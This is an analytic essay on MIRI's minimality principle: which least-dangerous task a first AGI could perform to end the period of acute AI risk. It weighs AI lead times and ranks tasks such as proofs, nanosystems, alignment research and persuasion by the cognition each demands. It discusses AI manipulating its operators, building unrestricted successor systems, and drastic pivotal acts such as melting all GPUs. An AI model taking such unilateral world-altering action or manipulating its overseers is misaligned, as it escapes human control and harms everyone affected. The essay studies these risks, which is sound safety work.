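# Searching for the least dangerous task that would end the period of acute AI risk

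## The dangerous period after the first AGI and the case for doing the minimum

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and solve problems across most fields at or above a human level. Some AI safety researchers think the first builders of AGI should use it for a single task, the least demanding one that would stop anyone else's AI from causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. This proposal took shape around 2017, mainly in the writing of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

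The case for doing the minimum rests on the difficulty of aligning an AI, which means getting it to pursue what its developers intend even when it is capable enough to do otherwise. Developers can notice and correct a weak system that pursues the wrong thing, but they may have no chance to do so with a system that plans better than they do, so they would have to align it correctly before switching it on.

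By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and most of the institute's research shifted to alignment. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development, but the reasoning below dates from years when it still thought a careful project might build the first AGI safely.

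People disagree about where AGI begins. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and notes that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several competing definitions, including a system that can perform most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and scores OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% would be AGI. That score dates from October 2025 and doesn't show how capable the systems of late 2026 are.

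The argument about danger depends on when somebody can run an AI strong enough to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could do that and nothing reliably prevents it. The choice of AGI definition matters little here, because a system could match a well-educated adult on every test and still be unable to cause such a catastrophe, while a system with uneven abilities that failed several of the tests might be capable enough in one field to cause one.

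In a written dialogue in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on why he thought alignment was so hard. In the best case Yudkowsky sketched for the start of this period, there is a window of three months to two years after developers become able to scale AGI to dangerously superhuman levels. During that window, only a few actors have the technology, and each can decide not to run it at a destructive strength. After that, too many people have code that would destroy the world if they turned its intelligence up.

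Restraint by the first developers therefore does not solve the problem, because it does not bind later developers. Someone has to use the window to change the situation. Yudkowsky would give that work to an AGI because if humans could do it unaided, they could do it today, and he knew of no act by which they could. An act that decisively changes humanity's prospects in this way is called a pivotal act.

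Yudkowsky did not derive the three-month or two-year figures from anything in the dialogue, and they are best read as rough guesses. The argument can hold even if they are quite far off, because it requires only that the window be shorter than the time it takes to solve alignment in full. It would fail if the leaders kept the technology to themselves for decades, or if most AGIs turned out to be harmless without special effort.

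### The minimality principle

Yudkowsky proposed a rule for this predicament in *Minimality principle*, an entry on the wiki Arbital that he last edited in October 2017. He assumes that, for the builders of the first sufficiently advanced AI, a slightly more powerful AI is also slightly more dangerous. He therefore argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that come right after it from destroying the world six months later. He also calls this the "Principle of Least Everything".

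The rule has the form of a constrained minimisation. Let $S$ be the set of plans that would in fact keep later AGIs from causing a catastrophe, and let $D(p)$ be the danger of the thinking that plan $p$ demands of the AI. The plan to choose is then

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p \in S} D(p).$$

Nobody can compute this, because there is no accepted measure of $D$ and no list of the members of $S$. The notation still helps separate two judgments that are easy to confuse, whether a plan is enough and how dangerous it is.

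Yudkowsky judges a plan's danger by the cognition it requires from the AGI, and Arbital's entry compares plans on this basis. An outsider would probably rank them by how alarming they look, such as how much machinery they involve or how many people they affect, and the two rankings can differ greatly. In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo proposed using an AGI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. This sounds tame because the product is research, but Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He preferred having a superintelligence engineer nanosystems (machines built at the molecular scale), although he considered that lethally dangerous too. Ngo still thought solving intellectual problems might well be safer than achieving outcomes in the world, and much of the later argument over candidate tasks depends on this disagreement.

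Choosing the best plan does not remove all dangerous thinking, so Yudkowsky applies the same rule inside the AI. If some class of thought is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the system should run as few instances of it as possible. His example is an AI that asks how it can achieve an end using strategies from every possible domain. Suppose the end is a new material. Unlike a search confined to chemistry, this search might return a way to manipulate the laboratory's staff if that were a shorter route.

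Yudkowsky accepts that the AI will sometimes need the wide search, but he wants routine operations to stay within one domain and wide searches to be rare and visible to the programmers. The AI would need explicit permission for each wide search, and human operators would check the results before anything went further. In the dialogue with Ngo, he expected the first deployable alignment solution to be roughly 98% not thinking about unneeded topics close to dangerous inventions, and 2% thinking about a dangerous topic without producing a strategy that kills people.

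Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't simply build an AI that lacks the dangerous abilities, because abilities come in bundles. He compares this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Training it to drive red cars also teaches it to drive blue cars, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. The developer can instead try to make a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. On this view, a developer who picks a modest task will still end up with a system capable of much more than the task requires, and will have to rely for safety on limits on what the system thinks about rather than on a lack of ability.

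### From a good future back to a minimal AGI

The Arbital entry assumes that the first AGI should be used to gain time and leave the larger questions alone. MIRI (2017) gave the reasons in the "Strategic background" section of its year-end fundraising post. It started from a desired outcome, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question until the answer was something people could do now.

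MIRI's goal was a good long-run future for all sentient beings, but it thought that people can say very little with confidence about what that would look like. Anyone who hurried to lock in a particular conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in the conception and in carrying it out. Humanity would therefore need a stable period in which to improve its judgment and solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI. That period cannot begin until the acute risk period ends, because people have to make irreversible decisions under time pressure as long as AGI threatens a catastrophe within a few decades.

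The case for a minimal task is that if ending the acute risk and achieving a good future are separate projects, the first AGI only has to end the acute risk. It does not need to embody a correct theory of human values, and its makers do not need to have one.

MIRI apparently changed its own goal around 2016, according to a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay critical of the institute's early strategy. The commenter recalls the switch as deliberate but is not confident of the date. MIRI had been aiming for an AI that would act on its own to bring about what humanity would want on reflection. It switched to aiming for a minimal AI for science and engineering that would stabilise the world, so that people could take up the harder problem later.

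A limited system might be harder to build than one that pursues human values, because an agent's goals have a fairly clean mathematical description, whereas "do this without undesirable side effects" requires a complicated definition of "undesirable". The reply from MIRI's side is mostly about timing. Even if the limited task is harder to specify, nobody is likely to get a full theory of human values running within months or a few years of the first AGI, and a rushed version that was only 95% right could do far more damage than a limited task with the same flaw.

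MIRI expected that ending the period of acute risk would require some new technology. It believed that several plausible technologies would work, but did not name them. It also expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period. It therefore thought the most likely way to get the protective technology in time was to have AGI develop it, by automating a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

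The AGI would be task-directed. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort, in contrast to a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. The AGI would also be what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI's reason was that alignment is already very difficult and each further capability makes it substantially harder.

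According to MIRI, a single project building such a system would need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and a technical lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would also have to understand what problem each part of the system was solving. MIRI doubted that they could do this with most approaches to AGI unless they had chosen the approach with that goal in mind. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

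The early steps in this argument are easier to accept than the later ones. Many people with no interest in pivotal acts would agree that humanity should not settle its long-term future in a hurry. The later steps are forecasts, chiefly that the remedy will be a technology and that AGI will be the first means of getting it. MIRI itself acknowledged that other, less probable paths deserved some of the world's resources.

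Keeping the first AGI minimal also leaves a political problem unsolved. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* objects that MIRI's plan of around 2013 would have given world-altering power to a small group that most people would not have trusted had they known. A minimal AGI has less thinking to do, but the people giving it orders are no less powerful. Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI concedes a similar point, that users of such a system face temptation for as long as they use it, while with a Sovereign the temptation falls mostly in the development phase.

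### Two misreadings of "Strategic background"

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected readers who had taken MIRI's list for its work plan. He wrote that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen in the world if outcomes were good. MIRI was not trying to develop AGI and was working only on the last item, by studying basic confusions about reasoning and decision-making so that future developers could recognise designs that are easier to align.

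MIRI was estimating which route is most probable "conditional on good outcomes", that is, if things go well. That probability can be high even if a good outcome is very unlikely, so the chain gives no grounds for optimism.

Other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was advising developers to do the least alignment work they could get away with and then deploy, or to rely on a weak system instead of a reliable one. Bensinger replied that developers should minimize capability in addition to making alignment the top priority and over-engineering the system for safety. Every extra capability has to be aligned and adds points of failure, so a careful project benefits from leaving it out, but building something small does not make a careless project careful. Bensinger also wanted the system to work, or at least fail safely, if it turned out much smarter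 than its developers intended.

A reader of the post asked about developers who have worked hard on safety but have one problem left, which they expect to appear only above a certain scale. Could they run the system well below that scale? The reply was that a project relying heavily on this with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. A promising design would not try to search for solutions that its operators do not want. If a design does run that search and fails only for lack of hardware, its safety depends on the developers having guessed correctly how much hardware is too much.

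Another commenter doubted that developers can choose minimal capability at all. Anyone who understands addition can add any two numbers, so it is hard to imagine a minimal arithmetician, and general intelligence might be the same. Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars lends some support to this view.

The test results of Hendrycks and colleagues are slight evidence for the opposite view. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so a machine can have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. But that gap existed whether or not anyone intended it, and mathematics and memory storage are not closely related. The minimality principle is more demanding because it requires developers to separate abilities deliberately, possibly ones as closely related as designing a useful molecular machine and designing a lethal one.

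### The order of the search

Anyone who accepts the principle of doing the minimum must first define how much an act has to achieve, and for how long, because without that threshold the least dangerous plan is to do nothing. One can then rank the acts that meet the threshold by how much thinking they require, and weigh the candidates people have proposed. Some of these would have the AI produce a new physical technology, and others would have it produce only proofs, research or advice. The choice of task then affects the design, since a system built for one bounded job can do without much that a general assistant needs.

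The search may also fail, either because no task within an AGI's reach would end the period of acute risk, or because the least dangerous task that would is still too dangerous to attempt. The minimality principle doesn't help in the second case, because it picks the least dangerous option however dangerous all the options are. Whether to attempt that task, and what to do instead, is a separate decision.

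## Deciding what an act must achieve to be enough

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale.

The billion-year requirement excludes acts that do not reduce the danger from AI, however valuable they are otherwise. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it fails the test because it would not change whether a later AI kills everyone. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also fails, because other developers would still be just as able to build dangerous AI.

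The word "pivotal" originally applied to disasters too, so an AI wiping out humanity would have been called a "pivotal catastrophe". This left alignment researchers without a crisp term for actions that win. By late 2021 they used "pivotal" only for good events that settle a win or drastically raise its probability.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act is slightly wider than the one the minimality principle needs. It includes an AI uploading fifty researchers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed, even though they might still fail to solve alignment. A sufficient act has to keep other actors' AI from causing a catastrophe for as long as needed, not just greatly improve the chance of doing so.

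### Why the definition is guarded

On Arbital, "pivotal act" is a guarded term, one defined strictly because people have a motive to stretch it. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant could work on making smarter-than-human AI safe, but might get nowhere. They could instead write a paper about truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles, which they know they can finish. They could easily connect that paper to extinction by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race.

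Every step of this argument might be true, but Arbital objects that it runs through "a large pool of goodness" with many other inputs. Truck drivers' jobs are one of many influences on economic growth, which is one of many influences on relations between countries. If the paper accounted for a thousandth of the change in growth, and growth for a hundredth of the change in hostility, the paper would account for one part in 100,000 of the change in hostility. The same objection applies to an AI that only proves theorems, because mathematics is one of many inputs to alignment research.

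This objection is about the size of a contribution, and people wouldn't need a rule of thumb if they could estimate that size directly. Arbital defends the rule on the grounds that solid numbers are unlikely to be available. The rule could exclude a contribution that happened to be large, but grant applicants have an obvious reason to make the opposite mistake and treat a small contribution as a large one.

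### The deck of cards

Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate the difference between a desirable act and a pivotal one. The aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones, and most of the other cards are lesser AI systems. The dealer keeps going until an ace turns up or some other card stops the deal.

Consumer demand for voice assistants does not remove the concern about general AI. Companies may build them to meet that demand, but AI development will continue afterwards.

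If the deck is well shuffled and a share $r$ of the aces is red, the first ace to turn up is red with probability

$$P(\text{red ace first}) = r.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of other cards or the speed of dealing, so a card that slows the deal by 1% isn't pivotal, and neither is one that removes a card other than an ace. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A joker that permanently prevents any ace from being drawn is hugely significant but not necessarily good, because it also keeps out the red aces.

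Arbital also considers a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, and calls it highly desirable but not pivotal. This verdict is easier to dispute, because one percentage point of humanity's future is worth an enormous amount, and fifty such cards would turn an even chance into a certainty. Arbital doesn't say where between a gain of one point and a gain of eighty a card becomes pivotal. The distinction works better as advice on what to look for than as a measure of value, and people who would rather collect many small gains can accept the distinction without giving up their approach.

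### How much time the leader has

How much an act must achieve depends on how many actors can build dangerous AI, how far they are behind the leader, how long the protection must last, and whether delay counts. We can partly answer the last question with the deck. Dealing more slowly does not change $r$, so delay only helps if somebody uses the time to raise $r$, for instance by finishing the safety work.

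Yudkowsky has offered rough figures for the number of rivals and their distance from the leader. His window of three months to two years dates from 2021. In the same dialogue, with Ngo, he guessed that the world might have AGI at roughly human level for less than five years before someone could destroy the world by turning it up. In 2022 he expected five more actors to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives a similar range, counted from when a developer correctly recognises that it can, within a year, build an AGI capable of science and engineering. On its estimate, humanity's destruction is very likely within five years of that point and plausible within three months or one year.

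These are guesses about a situation that has not arisen, but several groups have now measured how long AI developers stay ahead of one another, and the top companies do not stay ahead for long. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports ratings based on people choosing between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were also in the top tier.

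People's preference for one answer over another is weak evidence of dangerous capability, but a broader index of test results, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, shows the same crowding. The Decoder reports that the lead in this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 had held it for about a year.

China is somewhat further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a similar estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

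Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have the greatest effect on the number of actors. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind on each day from January to May 2026. The lag averaged four months when counted from the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that open-weight model. It averaged six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

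Open-weight models lag by a similar amount in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that leading open-weight models matched closed ones from 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on a different set of cyber tests. In August 2025, Epoch also found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

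The true gap may be larger. According to Epoch, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the leading open-weight model GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Even so, most of these lags fall in the lower half of Yudkowsky's window. If the same pattern held for AI that could cause extinction, the leader's closest rivals would catch up within months, and far more than five actors could have the capability within two years. But the pattern might not hold, because the measurements cover models that developers chose to release, and a developer who knew that a model could cause a catastrophe might not publish its weights. AISI also warns that its result does not predict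 whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The open-weight figures still mean that an act must achieve more to be enough. An agreement among the top three or four companies might remove the nearest competition, but developers about half a year behind would carry on, and nobody can recall a model once one of them has published its weights.

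### A leader with six months

Let $L$ be the leader's lead over the next actor who could cause a catastrophe, $B$ the extra time that an act buys, and $W$ the time the remaining safety work needs. If the work starts when the leader first has dangerous AI, and delay is all that the act provides, the act is sufficient only if

$$L + B \ge W.$$

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, the act holds everyone else back for one year, and the safety work takes five years. At best, the year begins just as the lead runs out, and the leader has $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ years, which is 3.5 years too few. If the year starts earlier, it overlaps with the lead and the shortfall is larger.

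The leader might be able to repeat the act. Four rounds would give 4.5 years in total and five would give 5.5, so the leader would need five. Each round would have to work against rivals who had seen the earlier ones, and there would probably be more rivals each time.

The leader could also try to work faster. Fitting five years of safety work into a year and a half would require working about 3.3 times as fast as planned, and AI might provide some of that speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates Anthropic's current progress at about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is for AI progress in general, but even if safety research also doubled in speed, the work would take two and a half years and the act would still fail. Rivals with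 similar tools would speed up too, which could shorten the lead.

The five years is the least certain number in this example. Amodei has argued that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He points out that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, and concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. He is making the same comparison as in the example, but with a real lead. Amodei's figure is lower partly because he is describing a large reduction in risk, which could still leave too much risk.

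Some delays that sound substantial are short on either view. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day wait in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for. In the model, superintelligence arrived 126 days later, a delay of about a third of a year. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

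Nobody knows $W$ well enough to plan around a fixed $B$. An act is therefore much easier to judge if the leader can keep up its protection for as long as necessary, because they do not have to guess in advance when the safety work will be finished.

### If defence keeps pace with attack

The calculation so far assumes that a catastrophe follows once a careless or hostile actor has dangerous AI. If defenders with equally good or better AI can reliably stop attacks, the act would have to achieve much less. The leader would only have to keep the defence ahead, without preventing anyone from building dangerous AI.

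On this view, a lag of a few months is useful in itself. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest systems before attackers have equivalents without safeguards. While the gap lasts, defenders get a new head start with each generation of models.

Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, goes further. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies in the same article that this is overstated because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

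Some direct evidence now supports Papadatos's point about speed. When programmers fix a security hole in open-source software, attackers can learn from the published fix where the hole was, and users remain exposed until they receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with the same model could find holes sooner, but that wouldn't get the update onto users' computers any faster.

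It is less clear how attackers would fare against a well-run defence. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from less than seven months earlier, at an estimated $46 per run. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this result is better evidence of the attacker's skill than of the balance between attack and defence.

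Computer security is also a forgiving test of the defence view, because a hospital can lose to ransomware and recover. Against an existential catastrophe, the defence has to succeed every time. If $n$ independent attempts each have a probability $p$ of causing one, humanity survives them all with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1% and a hundred attempts, this comes to about 37%. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since defenders learn from failed attacks. Even so, anyone who relies on defence needs $p$ to be tiny or $n$ to be small. Keeping $n$ small means limiting who has dangerous AI, and the defence view was supposed to make such limits unnecessary.

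The defence view could still be right for particular kinds of attack, and an act that blocked the worst of them would leave less for other acts to do. To be enough on its own, a defensive act would have to block every route to catastrophe that a rival's AI could find, including routes no human has thought of.

### Setting the threshold too low or too high

If the threshold is too low, useless acts pass. Arbital's example of a perfectly safe AI is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A determined advocate could argue that the rock is relevant to AI risk because someone might use it to smash the casing of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky made the same point when Ngo proposed AIs with various abilities removed, saying he could build a very safe rock for anyone who knew how to save the world with one. Anyone who proposes limiting an AI therefore has to explain what the limited AI would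 do and why that would stop everyone else.

The opposite mistake is to demand so much that only taking over the world qualifies. People can get there by steps that each look reasonable, asking first for protection that is certain, then for protection that lasts forever, and then for protection against every actor and every kind of misuse. Only someone with permanent control over everybody else could promise all of that. Applying the minimality principle would then mean choosing among takeovers.

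The billion-year definition doesn't require anyone to settle the next billion years now, though it may lead people to think so. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Arbital considers a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies only a borderline case, so political control on that scale isn't necessary for a pivotal act and may not be enough.

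Yudkowsky illustrates the required power with an AI that builds self-replicating nanosystems and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run advanced AI. He told Ngo that this was about the right level of power but not the easiest act to align, and that he did not plan to do it. In 2022 he called it a mild overestimate of what is needed. The example helps expose proposals that fall far short, but a developer who treated it as the minimum would reject easier acts that might be enough.

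## Ranking acts by the thinking they demand of the AI

If several acts would each end the period of acute risk, the minimality principle favours the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if the act itself looks drastic. Yudkowsky expects the catastrophe to come from the AI itself, so he asks whether a plan requires the AI to have skills it could use against people.

One hypothetical plan is to demolish a thousand buildings with ordinary explosives, and another is to send a single letter that would change any head of government's mind. The first is far more violent, but human engineers could plan it without an AI. The second looks harmless, but writing the letter would require a better understanding of human psychology than anyone has, and an AI with that understanding could also manipulate its own operators.

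Ranking acts by the thinking they demand leaves out the harm an act does when it works as planned. Demolishing the buildings might start a war even if the AI were perfectly aligned. Developers would have to weigh such harm separately.

### What makes thinking dangerous

Acts should be ranked first by how hard a problem the AI must solve, and only then by the problem's subject. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's dialogue, Yudkowsky pointed out that he could easily write a very safe program that outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, by having it print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The plan is useless because the hard part is working out how to do it. An AI that did this work would have to understand many complicated things and use that understanding to steer events, and it would be very dangerous if it steered them anywhere its developers hadn't hoped for.

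Nate Soares, who moderated the dialogue, added that a plan can be dangerous regardless of its author. He imagined a start-up plan that succeeds virtually every time anyone follows it. Such a plan would have to include ways to overcome any obstacle, including superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points. A plan that reliably stops every rival AI project would need similar methods, and their effectiveness wouldn't ensure that they served the right goal.

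Some kinds of thinking add to the danger, including searching for strategies across every domain and modelling minds in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes several risks of modelling minds. An AI that understands its programmers well enough can manipulate them, and one that understands AI minds can improve itself more easily. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might also be a person, whom the AI could wrong by running or deleting the simulation.

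Having an AI write AI code is dangerous for much the same reason as having it model AI minds. An AI that can do it well might build a system that is stronger than itself or lacks its restrictions.

The last feature is that some work allows only one try. An AI that designs molecules in simulation can fail thousands of times, and its developers can learn from each failure. They can't rehearse an act against every rival in the world, because people would notice the first attempt. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the AI's good behaviour would therefore have to carry over from safe training to a dangerous setting where nobody had tested it.

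### Nanosystems below alignment research

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky ranked engineering nanosystems as less dangerous than "solve alignment for us". He didn't give a full ranking, but his other remarks to Ngo imply one, listed here from least to most dangerous.

| Work | Why it ranks there |
|---|---|
| Proofs that a computer can check | The AI need not model the physical world or explain anything to people |
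| Science on data that others collected | The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world |
| New experiments and nanosystems | The AI also has to search for actions with particular physical consequences |
| Solving alignment | The AI has to write AI code and model human psychology |
| Persuading world leaders to stop AI | The AI has to manipulate people at a superhuman level |

Ngo suggested that an AI could supply arguments or demonstrations frightening enough to make leaders hold back AI progress. Yudkowsky called persuasion "just about the worst domain to try to align", though many people would probably rank it among the safer acts because the AI would only be producing arguments.

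Ngo thought intellectual problems were safer partly because evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete and did very little to optimise them for science. He therefore expected an AI equal to Einstein at science to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Systems trained mainly to predict things might understand the world better than people do and still lack most of the machinery for pursuing goals in it.

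Yudkowsky partly agreed, but thought that people who don't know what science and taking over the world have in common will overestimate how good an AI can get at one without the other. Ngo replied that there is an opposite bias, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this too, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

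Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether putting a person between the AI and the world helps. Yudkowsky asked what difference it makes whether a superintelligence sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or gives it to someone who retypes it into an email. Ngo then described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky thought this could be noticeably less dangerous, but still dangerous, because anyone could give it the real world as the hypothetical.

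The DNA example is convincing because the person retyping the sequence can't tell what it does. Ngo's distinction is more useful where people can check the output without trusting the AI, as they can with a formal proof. This suggests ranking intellectual work by how easily people can check it. Alignment research would still rank as fairly dangerous, because its results are hard to check.

Ngo also thought that an AI could have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky replied that the degree of ability matters less than the underlying capabilities it requires. Asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine would demand nearly as much of them as asking for a million, because the hard part is having the means to make any. If Ngo is right, developers can lower the danger gradually by choosing easier tasks. On Yudkowsky's view, the danger rises in steps, and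 an easier task helps only if it removes the need for an entire underlying capability.

It therefore matters whether an AI could design nanosystems without also being superhuman at understanding people. Yudkowsky answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He compared such an AI to a beaver, which builds dams using specialised abilities but has no general ability to learn new fields. The AI would need to be very specialised, because he thought an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

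### The order in which the skills arrived

The strategy would work best if AI became good at physical engineering before it became good at understanding minds and writing code. Arbital describes the desired system as one that understands the material world very well, possibly well enough to invent nanotechnology, but has very limited models of human minds.

AI has developed in nearly the reverse order. Language models learned human language first and programming soon afterwards. AI has not yet designed the kind of nanosystem Yudkowsky had in mind, but it now writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

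Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve the code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used the company's coding agent, Codex. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text and code with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped writing code altogether.

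These shares depend on what people count. Amodei said AI was writing 90% of the code on many Anthropic teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was closer to 50%. Lines of code are also a poor measure of thinking. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI had made engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast by April 2026, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

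A test that Anthropic runs on each new model is closer to the skill that worried Yudkowsky. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, so the model is superhuman at one well-defined part of AI research but weaker at directing that research.

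There is less direct evidence about how well AI can model human minds, but that skill has also come early. Anthropic lists theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, among the things that AI systems once failed at and later became good at. The training method probably explains much of this. People wrote most of the text that language models learn to predict, so a model that represents what writers know and want will predict it better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, similarly explains one of its points by saying that an AI that models human text at a human level must be doing something on a par with human thought.

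In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (September 2021), Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while it was still far from fully general. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might well prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but he did not expect one to design nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make before then. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem". So far, Ngo's forecast has done well for programming, and events haven't contradicted Yudkowsky's.

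Yudkowsky was comparing AIs strong enough to perform a pivotal act, and today's coding models may be well below that level, so the order of arrival also doesn't show that he ranked the dangers wrongly. He told Ngo that an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and that he worried more about the Einstein level. Redwood Research thinks current systems very likely can't do much misaligned thinking without people noticing. If so, developers have got through this stage partly because the systems are weak, and the same skills could be much more dangerous in a stronger system.

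The order in which AI abilities arrived is a bigger problem for the strategy. In 2021 a developer could picture choosing between a system that could reason about matter and one that could reason about minds and code. A 2026 language model can already reason a good deal about minds and code. Teaching it to design nanosystems would give it all three skills, while asking it to do alignment research would mostly use skills it already has. The nanosystem task might still require less thinking about people, but its safety would depend on keeping the model from using its abilities with minds and code.

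A developer could instead build a separate system for physical engineering. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, offers some precedent because it came out well before AI reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if designing nanomachines posed no new kind of problem, people could maybe do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He didn't think this was true, but he counted a specialised nanosystem designer among the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance.

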